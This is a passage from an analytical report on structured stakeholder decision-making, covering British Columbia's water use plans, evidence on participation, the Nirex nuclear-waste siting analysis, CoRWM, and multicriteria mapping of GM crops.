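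The "quality" adjustment to recreation days still used weights, which recreational users assigned to different reservoir levels. BC Hydro also kept a weighted sum for buying utility poles, where staff score competing bids. Its facilitators used to average the team's weights. When they instead showed the team the trade-offs that the weights implied, it became clear that people disagreed about the importance of pole quality mostly because they interpreted high and low scores differently. Averaging had hidden this misunderstanding, which the team could clear up by talking.

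### What became of the plans

The committees finished their meetings in 2004. Gregory and colleagues count 23 plans, with consensus on all but one. *Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making* also reports one failure but refers to roughly thirty facilities, presumably because some plans cover more than one. The record is impressive for disputes that had been heading to court, though much of the praise comes from BC Hydro and from consultants who ran the meetings. The process also had no comparison group, and controlled tests of the approach have had to use other decisions.

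The exception was the Cheakamus River. According to the Okanagan Basin Water Board's *Cheakamus Water Use Plan*, half the committee accepted the computer models and favoured lower flows, which the models predicted would create the most fish habitat in the main channel. The others wanted to monitor the interim flows for another three to five years before deciding. A better consequence table might not have settled this, because the members disagreed about whether to trust its numbers. BC Hydro, which belonged to the first group, then wrote a plan based on what the Board calls the majority view.

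A joint review of the Alouette and Stave plans began in 2021, 17 years after the Stave order. BC Hydro's *Stave River Water Use Plan* page reports that a committee of First Nations, regulators, local government and other stakeholders reached consensus in January 2025. BC Hydro applied to the Comptroller in December 2025. It expects the changes to help fish, better protect cultural heritage and make it easier to adapt to a changing climate. These benefits are again predictions, so the new operations will need the same kind of monitoring as the old ones.

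First Nations had a real but limited role in the original process. The guidelines required every committee to consider effects on First Nations, alongside power revenue, fish and floods. At Stave, Kwantlen's needs helped determine when the reservoir would be lowered, and the committee recommended giving Kwantlen a seat on the management committee. But the heritage objective covered only sites, access and artefacts, and although the dams stood on a First Nation's territory, it sat on each committee as one participant among many. Participants could raise any concern, but the process could address it only by changing how the dams were operated, not by changing the dams themselves.

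The reviews have changed the first of these limits more than the second. In 2025, BC Hydro worked with Kwikwetlem First Nation to lead the public sessions on the Coquitlam and Buntzen plan. The review will revisit issues that the original plan left unresolved, but it covers only operations and excludes new infrastructure and revenue sharing (BC Hydro, 2026). A First Nation that wants a share of the income from the river must therefore seek it outside the review.

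### Letting a computer look for options

A committee can manage a dozen options, but an energy system can have thousands of workable designs. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used stakeholders' objectives to guide a computer search through these designs. They applied this to the campus of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and needs to stop emitting carbon.

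An ordinary optimisation model finds the cheapest system that meets demand. A technique called modelling to generate alternatives goes on to look for very different systems that cost only slightly more. If c* is the lowest possible cost, it considers every technically workable system x that satisfies

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε)c*

where ε is the extra cost that people will tolerate. If ε is 0.1, for example, a system may cost up to 10 percent more than the cheapest. The usual version looks for differences in the equipment, such as more solar panels and fewer heat pumps, whether or not anyone cares about them.

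Bergup and colleagues interviewed eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution and organised their objectives in a hierarchy with measurable attributes. They then estimated how much each technology contributes to each attribute, so that the computer could look for systems that differed in ways the stakeholders cared about. It produced 691 options, which they scored using the stakeholders' preferences. The results showed where people agreed or conflicted, and how much of a given technology they would accept.

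The best option may be missing from any fixed list, and this partly solves that problem. But the cost limit is a trade-off between money and everything else, and it excludes options before the computer uses any of the stakeholders' preferences. If all eleven would pay 20 percent more for a much quieter system, a limit of 10 percent would still exclude it. The search can also vary only what the model contains. If a model of the Puntledge had recorded the river's flow only once a week, a search could not have found the option of releasing water on Saturday mornings.

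## Whether structured stakeholder processes improve decisions or their acceptance

Nearly all of British Columbia's water use committees reached consensus, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether ordinary meetings would have done as well. Consensus is also only one possible benefit of structured processes. Their advocates make four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

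| Claimed improvement | Usual measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People reason better | The range of issues and trade-offs they consider | They can consider everything and still choose badly |
| The decision is better | New facts, corrected mistakes and new options | Nobody sees what the agency would have decided otherwise |
| Participants are more satisfied | Questionnaires | People who gave up their time may want to think well of the result |
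| Outsiders accept the decision | Surveys, protests and lawsuits | Outsiders may accept a bad decision, or never hear of a good one |

The second claim is the hardest to test because people with different values disagree about which decision is best. But some choices are mistakes by everyone's standards. If the finance and fishing groups at the dam chose Plan Z when they could have had Plan X with a $1 million fish ladder, they would have picked a plan that both groups score lower. An evaluator can look for such missed options, and check whether the predicted effects came true, without deciding whose values are right.

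### Fourteen workshops about salmon

*Testing a Structured Decision Approach* (Arvai, Gregory and McDaniels, 2001) reports the most direct test of structure, an experiment in British Columbia that compared two kinds of workshop on the risks that hydroelectric dams pose to salmon habitat. Six groups of 7 to 10 people attended conventional workshops, which concentrated on the options, and eight similar groups attended workshops organised around what the participants valued.

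Arvai and his co-authors expected participants in the value-focused workshops to discuss more of the relevant issues and face the main trade-offs. They also expected these participants to be more comfortable and satisfied with their decision, and to think it reflected their concerns. They report that the results supported their hypotheses, and conclude that the structure led to more thoughtful and better-informed decisions.

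Gregory adds that each group in the comparison had about fifty adults, and that those who received fuller information about values and trade-offs felt more stress. This needn't contradict the other results, since people can find a decision stressful to make and still be content with it. But it does suggest that a pleasant meeting is weak evidence that participants thought carefully.

One weakness is that the measure of reasoning resembles the method being tested. In his doctoral thesis, *Linking prescriptive and descriptive risk communication approaches*, Arvai judged quality partly by how thoroughly people considered a range of issues and whether they addressed their own values when choosing. A workshop that leads people through their values should do well on that measure. The result is still useful because ordinary participation often doesn't achieve even this. Gregory cites interviews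 with people active in American watershed planning, in which fewer than half said that taking part had helped clarify the issues.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. People in the same workshop influence each other, so a hundred people in 14 groups provide less evidence than a hundred people who never met. If n is the number of people, m the size of each group and ρ the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups, then

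effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 people work in groups of seven and ρ is 0.2 (an illustrative value), the effective sample size is about 45. That is enough to detect a large difference between the two kinds of workshop, but a small one could easily be due to chance.

Gregory and McDaniels also practise the method they tested. Their results may be sound, but people who believe in one kind of workshop may run it with more skill and conviction than the other, so it would be valuable for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the experiment. A workshop experiment also cannot show that a river ends up with more salmon or that an agency will follow the advice.

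Wilson and Arvai (2006), in *Evaluating the Quality of Structured Environmental Management Decisions*, pointed out that advocates had recommended structured methods largely because of what decision makers reported about their own behaviour. People who have just worked through a list of objectives may feel that their choice followed from it, whether or not it did. Wilson and Arvai therefore gave participants three related environmental problems and compared their assessments of their own decisions with the options they actually chose, which is a much better test than a questionnaire alone.

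### What outsiders hear about the process

Most people affected by a decision never attend a meeting about it, so Arvai ran a second experiment to test whether they would support a risky policy more if they heard that it came from a structured process with public participation. According to *Interdisciplinary scholar weighs risks and benefits* (Mason, 2001), the policies concerned space exploration, such as the use of nuclear power on NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn. Support was higher when people heard about participation, though they tended to be more satisfied with the process than with the decision.

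A chapter of *The Effects of Public Participation*, a 2008 National Academies review for the US government, treats one such result (Arvai 2003) as a sign that participation makes decisions legitimate. That reading is reasonable, but the effect comes from what people believe about the process. An agency could win the same support for a bad decision, or by exaggerating the public's influence on it. Higher acceptance is therefore not evidence that participation improved the decision.

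### Agreement inside the room

Experiments can isolate one feature of a process, but they provide little evidence about what happens when agencies use participation in real decisions. The largest body of evidence on that is a survey of published cases. Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, screened more than 1,800 case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions since 1970 and kept 239. They and other coders read each case and recorded over 100 features of its setting, process and results. They then scored how far the process had achieved five goals among participants.

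| Goal | Cases scoring high | Cases scoring low |
|---|---|---|
| Educating participants | 77% | 9% |
| Improving the decision | 68% | 18% |
| Resolving conflict | 61% | 21% |
| Incorporating public values | 58% | 15% |
| Building trust in agencies | 45% | 41% |

Each percentage covers only the cases with good enough evidence on that goal, from 86 cases for trust to 195 for public values. The scores also depend on the coders' judgement. Beierle and Cayford required pairs of coders to agree at least two-thirds of the time, which is a fairly weak standard when most cases score high. Two coders who assigned education scores at random, in the proportions that the survey found, would still agree about 62 percent of the time. The coders' actual agreement may have been well above the minimum.

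About half the cases were what Beierle and Cayford call dispute resolution, in which a small group explicitly seeks consensus, often through negotiation or mediation. The rest were hearings, public meetings, workshops and committees that didn't need to reach consensus. The consensus-seeking groups scored high more often on each of the five goals, but their members were less representative of the public and less likely to consult anyone outside the group. Only 15 percent of the negotiations and mediations had any effective outreach.

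Stakeholders can agree on a plan that the wider public rejects. Near Rochester, New York, the state conservation agency picked 11 stakeholders for a task force on deer. They agreed on how to control the population with little input from anyone else, and the state adopted their plan. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents won an injunction that delayed the plan, and someone used fake pipe bombs to threaten two households that supported it. In a federal negotiation over cleaner petrol, businesses, environmental groups and regulators found a solution that suited them, but nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for it, and the drivers were furious.

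Counting every agreement as a success can mislead evaluators, since a group sometimes agrees because someone is missing. In 36 percent of the 73 consensus-seeking cases Beierle and Cayford examined that had resolved their conflict, agreement became possible or easier because the process excluded certain groups, dissenters left or participants avoided an issue. Those who stay may also give way to each other. Gregory cites psychological research in which group members conform even when the others are wrong, and mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

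Some practitioners reject agreement as the goal for much the same reason. *Decision Aiding, Not Dispute Resolution* (2001), which uses the Alouette River talks as its example, argues that pursuing consensus can deprive decision makers of insight and lead to worse policies, and recommends using structured methods to inform the decision instead. On this view, a committee that splits but clearly explains its disagreement has done its job, and the Cheakamus committee, which split over whether to trust the computer models, may deserve more credit than its record suggests.

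The survey has two other weaknesses that bear on the water use plans. One is that published cases lean towards success, since people seldom write up a process that collapsed early. Beierle and Cayford found some of this bias but concluded that it didn't change their main findings. Their conclusion is more convincing for the comparison between types of process than for the percentages in the table, because adding the missing failures would probably lower the share of cases scoring high and raise the share scoring low.

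The comparison has a different problem, because nobody assigned disputes to processes at random. Agencies may choose negotiation when a few well-organised groups are already willing to deal, and such disputes would be easier to settle by any method. In *Democracy in Practice*, Beierle and Cayford name participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness as key factors in success. A responsive agency might also do well with an ordinary hearing. Even with random assignment, the comparison would support few conclusions about weights or value functions, because a group can seek consensus without using either.

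### What the reviews add

The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that public participation improves the quality of federal environmental decisions and makes them more legitimate "when done correctly". If evaluators decide whether a process was done correctly after seeing how it turned out, they can attribute any failure to poor execution, and no failure would count as evidence against participation.

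The review partly avoids this by setting out principles that an agency can follow from the start. It says, as quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, that agencies must have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions" and that the power to define the questions is critical. An evaluator could check both the agency's commitment and who defines the questions before the first meeting. The Department of Energy's repository study would have failed the second test because no resident of the candidate states helped decide what the analysts asked about trade-offs.

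Reviews of multi-criteria analysis cover methods closer to those used in these cases, but they mostly describe what analysts did. *Complementary use of the Ecosystem Service Concept and Multi-criteria Decision Analysis* (Marttunen, Mustajoki and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 articles, selected from 206 on water and the benefits that people get from nature. Most of the case studies elicited stakeholders' preferences. This is encouraging, but the sample covers only one part of the field, and other kinds of application may consult people less. The review also collected the advantages and drawbacks that each article reported. These reports are useful for learning about the difficulties of an analysis, but people who have just completed one are not neutral judges of whether it was worthwhile.

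### A utility evaluates its own method

An evaluation from Michigan shows that describing a process as "stakeholder" engagement can guarantee little. *Evaluation of Stakeholder Assessment and Engagement Techniques* (Ko, Norton and Daigger, 2025) tried a range of techniques at the Great Lakes Water Authority, which serves about four million people in and around Detroit. The techniques were applied to two decisions, about treating sewage sludge and about replacing the equipment that removes debris and grit from wastewater.

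They interviewed nine of the authority's staff for the first decision and four for the second. They kept the sludge interviews internal because the authority was still preparing a confidential request for proposals. The grit decision was nearly complete, so they reconstructed it afterwards. Its "social score", which had a category for public benefit, also came from interviews with staff.

Ko and his co-authors conclude that interviews help to identify the relevant people and objectives, and that multi-criteria analysis improves interaction between stakeholders and decision makers. The first conclusion seems fair for the sludge decision, where the interviews produced a draft hierarchy of objectives. Thirteen interviews inside one organisation are not enough evidence for the second. The study also had no comparison group, co-author Norton worked for the authority, and all three researchers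 were testing a decision process from their own earlier research.

That process also makes agreement useless as evidence, because it ends only when the decision makers and stakeholders have a way forward they can support. If they don't agree, they reframe the problem and look for new options.

### Comparisons that agencies could make

Practitioners can reply that nobody can run a randomised trial on real decisions about rivers and waste sites. The National Academies chapter makes a more precise version of this point, which is that even an experiment with one changed feature needs more processes than researchers can usually find. A rough calculation supports it. Suppose that 60 percent of plans escape a lawsuit after ordinary consultation and 80 percent do after a structured process. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial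 would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

decisions of each kind. British Columbia produced 23 water use plans in total.

The chapter suggests quasi-experiments, which compare similar decisions made with different amounts of participation. These can't rule out that agencies chose participation for the easier disputes, but an evaluator can at least match cases on how many groups were involved and how hostile they were beforehand.

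A province with many plans to write could better evaluate the committees by drawing lots for the order. Every river would still get a committee, and those waiting their turn would serve as a comparison group for the first few years. Surveys of local residents could then show whether trust in the power company rose faster where a committee was at work. With 23 rivers, the study could detect only large effects, and fish would respond too slowly to measure in that time.

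Agencies could also randomise a single step. For a large decision, two committees with similar members could work separately on the same problem, one with explicit weights and one without. Independent raters could then read the transcripts without being told which method each committee had used. If two committees using the same method recommended different plans, the choice would depend heavily on the committee's membership, which would be useful to know before treating the recommendation as the public's view.

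The easiest improvement would be to write down the criteria for success before the process begins and have someone other than the analysts apply them. At Stave, for example, an outside evaluator could compare the predicted rise in the reservoir's carbon production with the monitoring results and ask people who never attended a meeting what they thought of the river.

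## Nuclear waste in Britain: from expert weights to a public committee

In 1988 Nirex, a company owned by Britain's main producers of radioactive waste, used a multi-attribute analysis to shortlist sites for a deep repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. It later had to defend the analysis at a public inquiry, and outsiders were able to check it line by line, which is rare for such analyses. After Nirex lost, the government appointed a committee that used the same sort of model in a very different way.

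### Twelve specialists and 12 sites

Phillips's written evidence to the inquiry, *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to Be Investigated for Their Suitability*, describes how he ran the analysis. Between September and November 1988 he met 12 specialists five times at the London School of Economics. Four worked for Nirex, two for the British Geological Survey and two for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and the other four were transport and planning consultants. They sat at a round table while a colleague typed their judgements into a computer, which immediately showed the effect on the ranking.

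Phillips first asked the specialists who would care about the choice. Their list included residents, environmental groups, the Treasury and Britain's European neighbours. The specialists then played the parts of these stakeholders and wrote down the factors that mattered in those roles. No real resident or environmental group took part, although early results from a public consultation by Nirex somewhat influenced the attributes and weights.

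The group settled on 30 attributes: four for costs, eight for safety, nine for the environment and nine for "robustness", which included familiar engineering and predictable geology. Specialists scored the sites on the attributes in their own fields, and the others challenged those scores. Phillips reports that nearly every score changed as a result.

For most attributes the group used swing weighting, but it weighted the four costs in proportion to their ranges in pounds. It then weighted the four main headings against each other. Equal weights implied trade-offs between money and deaths that the group found unacceptable, so it settled on 100 for costs, 20 for robustness and 10 each for safety and the environment. Like all swing weights, these compared the importance of the differences between the sites, so they didn't mean that costs were ten times as important as safety in general.

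Because the cost weights were proportional to pounds, any weight in the model can be converted into money. Costs had 71.4 percent of the total weight and a combined range of £7.25 billion, so each percentage point was worth about £100 million. Accidental deaths among workers ranged from 0 to 45 and had 0.14 percent of the weight, or about £14 million. That is a little over £300,000 a death, which matches the value Phillips says the group put on a life. He adds that this was twice what the National Radiological Protection Board recommended at the time.

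Equal weights would have given safety ten times as much weight relative to costs, implying a value of about £3 million per life. The specialists rejected that figure as far too high, but people living beside a transport route might not have.

### How Sellafield B came first

The group tried the base weights and several other sets, some meant to imitate outside interests. Sellafield B was a site in volcanic rock near the Sellafield nuclear works in Cumbria, and Dounreay was a nuclear site on Scotland's north coast. Sites 6 and 7 were in old, hard rock under layers of sediment.

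| Weights (costs, robustness, safety, environment) | Sellafield B | Site 6 | Site 7 | Dounreay | Offshore West Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (100, 20, 10, 10) | **87** | 85 | 85 | 81 | 55 |
| Economic (200, 40, 0, 10) | **88** | 86 | 86 | 82 | 50 |
| Equal (100 each) | 77 | **80** | 77 | 76 | 64 |
| National environmental (0, 20, 20, 20) | 72 | **77** | 73 | 74 | 68 |
| Local (0, 10, 50, 50, with other changes) | 71 | 68 | 66 | 60 | **83** |

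Sellafield B won only under the two sets of weights that put more than 70 percent on costs. Its main advantage over Site 6 was transport. A large amount of Britain's waste is already at Sellafield, as West Cumbria MRWS's *Final Report* notes, so moving waste to Sellafield B over 50 years would cost about £330 million less, a saving worth 3.2 points. Site 6 gained 1.4 points for more predictable geology and 1.2 for exposing the most affected person to less radiation after closure.

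Sellafield B's lead over Site 6 was fragile. The two sites were level on safety and the environment combined, while Sellafield B was 5 points ahead on costs and 13 points behind on robustness. With the weight on costs at 100, Site 6 would overtake Sellafield B if the weight on robustness rose from the group's choice of 20 to more than about 38.

### When a model is good enough

Phillips was trying to produce a shortlist, not find a winner. He calls a model "requisite" when it is just detailed enough to settle the question at hand. The group compares the model's results with its own intuitions, and if something feels wrong, it looks for the fault in one or the other. It stops when nobody feels uneasy and no new ideas come up.

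This saved a good deal of work. Phillips didn't test fully for preferential independence, and he didn't ask for confidence intervals on three of the safety attributes, because their weights were too small to matter. The rule for deciding when to stop is sensible, but it depends on who takes part. Twelve specialists, a third of them employed by the client, can stop having doubts long before a hostile geologist or a local councillor would.

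The group agreed unanimously on three lists, of three, four and five sites. The shortest had Sellafield B, either Site 6 or Site 7, and either Dounreay or Site 2, another hard-rock site. The specialists described the offshore sites as so poor overall that Nirex should investigate them only if the land-based sites failed. Yet Offshore West Deep had come first, 12 points ahead of Sellafield B, under the weights they had imagined for local people.

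There was a good practical reason to leave the site out. Knipe's *Assessor report* (1996), written by the engineering geologist who advised the planning inspector, infers from the site's scores that it was almost impossible to investigate. That is a reason to drop the site before the analysis, but it doesn't show that the recommendations held when the values changed.

Nirex's board then chose Sellafield B, Dounreay and Site 2. All three sites were on the list of five, but the board left out Sites 6 and 7, which were on the list of three. As in the American site ranking two years earlier, the people who commissioned the model used it selectively. Nirex soon dropped Site 2 because of a proposed conservation designation, and later withdrew Dounreay.

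### The inquiry

In 1994 Nirex applied to build an underground laboratory at Longlands Farm, near Sellafield, with two shafts up to 1,020 metres deep. Cumbria County Council refused permission and Nirex appealed. The inquiry sat for 66 days between September 1995 and February 1996, according to McDonald's inspector's report, *Appeal by United Kingdom Nirex Limited*.

Greenpeace called five expert witnesses. One was Andrew Stirling, who went on to develop multicriteria mapping, and whose chapter *On the Nirex MADA* appeared in a book of the objectors' evidence. (MADA stands for multi-attribute decision analysis.) Phillips answered him point by point:

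| Stirling's point | Phillips's reply |
|---|---|
| Used properly, the method optimises the choice | No analysis of human judgements can. It recommends what is relatively best, given its assumptions |
| The weights look falsely precise | The group used at most two significant figures. The decimals came from multiplying weights together |
| The model gave weight to local experience of nuclear sites | The weight was only 1.3 percent and had almost no effect |
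| Weights should represent wider society | Society has many sets of weights. The group imitated several, and its recommendations held |
| The analysis needed systematic sensitivity tests | It had them |
| The weights mix an attribute's importance with its power to separate the sites | Nobody can separate the two completely. A weight reflects both the size of a range and how much people care about it |
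| The scoring seemed to apply a strict safety threshold | The curve fell gradually to zero at the limit and then stayed flat |
| Every site scored 100 on one safety attribute | A site that the group later dropped had scored 0 |

Phillips is right about what weights mean. His answer about the attribute with identical scores is also sound, and Knipe accepted the principle behind it.

Phillips's reply on local experience is weaker. Sellafield B scored 100 on that attribute and Site 6 scored 0, which contributed 1.3 points to Sellafield B's lead. The total lead, calculated from the scores and weights Phillips published, was about 1.6 points, so removing the attribute would have left the two sites almost level. Sellafield B would still have been on the shortlist, which is the result Phillips was defending.

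The dispute over society's weights matters most for public decisions, and each man was partly right. Phillips was correct that an average for the whole country would have hidden the disagreement, but he could have asked actual residents and campaigners for their weights and kept the results separate. Specialists playing the role of a resident can imagine that she cares about noise and safety, but they have to guess how much money she thinks a small reduction in risk is worth.

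The group tested the model's sensitivity by varying every weight. Phillips reports that pessimistic scores had little effect on the order and that the same sites stayed in front. Knipe reports that in the same test Sellafield B fell from first to fifth, mainly because its geology was so uncertain. The two accounts can both be true, because a site can drop four places and still be in a leading group with similar scores. But Knipe's account is more useful to a company about to spend years drilling at one site.

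Knipe also faulted the safety curve. It gave a score of 0 both to a site that just met the official risk target and to one that missed it by a wide margin, so it couldn't show how badly a site might fail. A site with half the permitted risk scored about 35. On pessimistic assumptions, only three of the nine remaining sites met the target, and Sellafield B was not among them.

### What the weights couldn't repair

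Knipe thought the weights on the geological attributes were "not unreasonable at the time", provided that earlier screening had removed sites with poor geology. His most damaging finding was that Sellafield B hadn't gone through all of that screening.

Nirex had started with nearly 500 sites. It cut about 120 of them to 39 purely on geology, keeping those likely to be best at holding back groundwater, and added Sellafield B only afterwards. Knipe would have expected the site to be rejected early in the selection. The ground slopes steeply towards the sea, which drives water through the rock, and the volcanic layers are complicated and hard to predict.

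This undermines the case for the additive model as well as for the site. In a weighted sum, cheap transport can make up for poor geology. Phillips defended this by arguing that screening had left only sites that were at least acceptable on everything that mattered. If one site skipped the main geological test, it could score well for being cheap even though no one had shown that its geology was acceptable.

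Greenpeace objected that the specialists had brought geology back at the end, to add variety to their lists, instead of changing the weights and running the model again. Knipe had some sympathy with the specialists, because different kinds of rock were hard to compare on paper and it was worth keeping several under consideration. But he thought that if geology was going to decide the lists, Site 6 belonged above Sellafield B. The group itself had estimated that the sites in rock like Site 6's were more than ten times safer.

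The site where Nirex wanted to dig also differed slightly from the one the specialists had scored. The original Sellafield B lay under a school estate and had a layer of limestone that might contain cavities, so Nirex moved the search to nearby land without the limestone.

John Gummer, the environment secretary, dismissed the appeal on 17 March 1997 (Hansard, 1997). Prospect's *Nuclear dustbin blues* quotes him on the project's poor design and on "scientific uncertainties and technical deficiencies". Better weights from more people might have put another site first, but they couldn't have reduced the scientific uncertainty about the rocks at Sellafield.

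### A committee that started again

According to POST (1997), a briefing for Parliament, the Sellafield proposal would go no further until the government had reviewed its whole policy. In November 2003 that review passed to the new Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM). The government asked it to find a solution that would protect people and the environment and "inspire public confidence".

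CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) blames thirty years of failure on attempts to impose technical answers without public support. The committee therefore asked what Britain should do with its more dangerous waste and set aside the question of where to put it. This waste came to about 478,000 cubic metres, enough to fill the Royal Albert Hall five times. The long list of options included firing it into space. The shortlist was long-term storage, geological disposal, geological disposal in a repository kept open for longer, and shallower disposal for some waste from dismantled reactors.

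Specialists scored the shortlisted options on 11 headline criteria, and the committee's own members set the weights. Phillips worked on this model too, so the method had hardly changed. The members had been chosen for a range of scientific, social, economic and environmental expertise, and none represented a company that wanted a site.

The committee also heard from far more people than Nirex's specialists had. It ran four rounds of public engagement, with citizens' panels, round tables and a national forum for stakeholders. A schools project in Bedfordshire involved 1,305 students, and about 700 people and organisations sent in responses. Anyone could watch the committee's plenary meetings and ask questions. The public could therefore tell the committee what mattered to them, instead of specialists having to imagine it. But the members still decided how these views should affect the weights,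 so the final model used the members' own values, informed by what they had heard.

CoRWM rated its own programme among the most influential in British public decision making, and reported that nearly all respondents to its consultation supported its draft recommendations. Those respondents were self-selected, and the rating was the committee's assessment of its own work. However, the committee recorded the contributions and published its reasoning, which provides some evidence for its claim of influence.

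### Two assessments and one recommendation

Alongside the scoring, the members made what they called a "holistic" assessment, in which they discussed each option as a whole. They drew on the scientific evidence, the public's views and ethical arguments without combining them into a weighted sum. One ethical question was whether it is fairer to later generations to bury the waste, which spares them the work of guarding it, or to keep it in stores, which leaves them free to choose something better. People can still disagree about this when they agree on every score in a model.

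CoRWM says the different kinds of knowledge mostly reinforced each other. This is somewhat reassuring, because a result that appears only when someone multiplies scores by weights is suspect. But it isn't an independent check, because the same members made both assessments using the same evidence. Agreement from a second committee that hadn't seen the scores would have been much stronger evidence.

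The final recommendation had three parts: eventually bury the waste deep underground, store it safely until then, and build the repository only where a local community is willing to take part. Storage, which had been a rival to disposal on the shortlist, became the first stage of the plan. The third part was about how to choose a site, which could not be settled with a model that compared kinds of storage and disposal.

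The model therefore had much less influence in 2006 than in 1988. Nirex's specialists drew their shortlists directly from it, adding some geological judgement at the end, whereas CoRWM treated its scores as one source among several and left the decision to ministers. This meant the committee didn't depend on a single disputed weight, and people who distrusted the arithmetic had a reason to stay involved. The drawback, as with British Columbia's water committees, is that outsiders can't rework a discussion using their own values.

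CoRWM also had an easier task. It recommended geological disposal without specifying a location, so nobody had to accept a repository nearby to support it. Agreement on geological disposal is weak evidence of whether people would have agreed on Site 6.

### Canada, and the search for willing hosts

Canada reached a similar recommendation in much the same way. Under a 2002 law, the owners of the waste set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which had to compare three ways of handling used nuclear fuel: leaving it at the reactors, storing it centrally, or burying it deep in rock. In 2004 an assessment team compared them using multi-attribute utility analysis, with objectives that included fairness and adaptability as well as safety, security and cost.

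In 2005 the organisation proposed a fourth option rather than simply picking the one with the highest score. The plan would proceed in stages and end in deep burial, but allow for central storage on the way and for changes as people learned more. The government accepted it in 2007. In both countries, comparing fixed options led to a plan that combined them. This is a good use of such a model, but it would be hard to do the same with a list of sites, because a single repository can't be split between two towns.

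Canada and Britain both sought volunteer communities instead of going back to ranking sites by formula and then trying to persuade the community at the top-ranked site. Canada invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. Britain started with councils in west Cumbria. West Cumbria MRWS explains that under the British scheme, a community could withdraw at any point before the end of the site investigations.

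A community's right to withdraw differs from a heavy weight on its concerns because no saving elsewhere can override it. In Nirex's model, a large enough saving on transport could outweigh anything local people cared about, even under fairly generous weights for safety and the environment. The drawback of a right to withdraw is that choosing a site for its geology has to wait until communities volunteer, and the best rock may lie under a place that never does.

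Willingness also depends on who may speak for a community. In January 2013 the two district councils in west Cumbria voted to continue the search, but the county council voted against it and the process stopped. Britain began a new search for volunteers in 2018. A candidate area in Lincolnshire dropped out in 2025, leaving two, both in the part of Cumbria around Sellafield. As of 2026 Britain has not chosen a site.

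Canada is further ahead. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario, after both the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to go forward. The repository still needs regulatory approval before construction can begin.

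## Mapping disagreement about genetically modified crops

When Phillips defended Nirex's model, he pointed out that society has many sets of weights. Andrew Stirling, who had criticised the model at the inquiry, built his own method, multicriteria mapping, around the same fact. Interviewers record each participant's options, criteria, scores and weights separately and don't combine them into one answer.

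In 1998 and 1999, Stirling and Mayer applied multicriteria mapping to Britain's bitter dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, as they report in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001). Sue Mayer belonged to GeneWatch UK, a non-governmental organisation concerned about GM technology, but the food company Unilever funded the work. Its strategy director, Christine Drury, worked with them, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*. A round table of groups with very different views oversaw the project, so neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda.

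### Twelve interviews

The researchers interviewed 12 leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations. Everyone assessed the same six strategies for growing oilseed rape: organic farming, integrated pest management (intended to reduce chemical use), conventional intensive farming, and GM farming under three different policy frameworks. Participants could also add their own strategies, and together they added 18.

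Each of the 12 participants then defined criteria for judging the options, about ten on average and 117 in total. Official regulation didn't cover everything on anyone's list, even the lists of participants from government and industry.

Each participant then gave every option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic and one under optimistic assumptions, and explained the difference. In the method's current handbook, *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) allow 60 to 90 minutes for scoring and only 10 to 20 for weights. They consider the reasons people give at least as important as the numbers.

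Finally, the participant weighted the criteria, and the software worked out a range for each option:

lowest score = Σ wⱼ × pessimistic scoreⱼ

highest score = Σ wⱼ × optimistic scoreⱼ

In an invented example, a participant has just two criteria:

| Option | Wildlife (weight 0.6) | Cost (weight 0.4) | Overall range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 70 to 90 | 30 to 60 | 54 to 78 | 66 |
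| GM | 20 to 80 | 70 to 90 | 40 to 84 | 62 |

Organic farming has the highest midpoint score, but GM farming has both the highest and the lowest possible scores, so the choice depends on how cautious this person wants to be. The low end of each range assumes that the option does badly on all the criteria at once, and the high end assumes that it does well on all of them. Either may be very unlikely.

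The researchers varied the weights to see what happened to the ranking, and participants could revise their answers until the result reflected their position.

### Where the participants differed

The published map has separate charts for ten perspectives, grouped into academic scientists, government advisers, public interest groups and industry. Organic farming beat the GM strategies on environmental criteria across a wide range of perspectives. It also tended to do best overall, though participants disagreed more about that. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops to legal ones, and voluntary controls were the government's policy at the time.

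The charts were less polarised than the public argument. From one industry participant's perspective, organic farming did as well as any GM option. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some non-GM strategies at their worst.

Stirling and Mayer concluded that disagreement came more from framing than from technical uncertainty or different weights, though weights explained part of it. Framing here means which issues people included, how they defined them, and what they thought a good measure of performance would be. Some people who appeared to disagree about scores therefore disagreed about what to score.

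This is plausible, but the method can't measure it exactly. At Sandia, everyone used the same seven factors, so the analysts could combine one group's weights with another group's scores and see what changed. That isn't possible when each person has a different list of criteria. Participants also frame the problem for themselves, so the method will show more differences in framing than one that gives everyone the same list. And because the researchers picked the 12 participants, their support for organic farming doesn't measure public opinion.

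### Bringing in citizens

All 12 participants were specialists of some kind. In a commentary on the study, Wakeford noted that multicriteria mapping can be part of a method of citizen participation but is not one itself.

*Deliberative mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a method that combines the interviews with citizens' panels. Its main British trial, which produced a report to the Wellcome Trust in 2003, dealt with the "kidney gap", the shortage of kidneys for transplant. Specialists and citizens appraised options for closing the gap and had chances to question each other. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains that organisers recruit the citizens systematically, for example with a stratified sample, which draws people from each of several social groups. They then split the citizens into smaller panels to make discussion easier.

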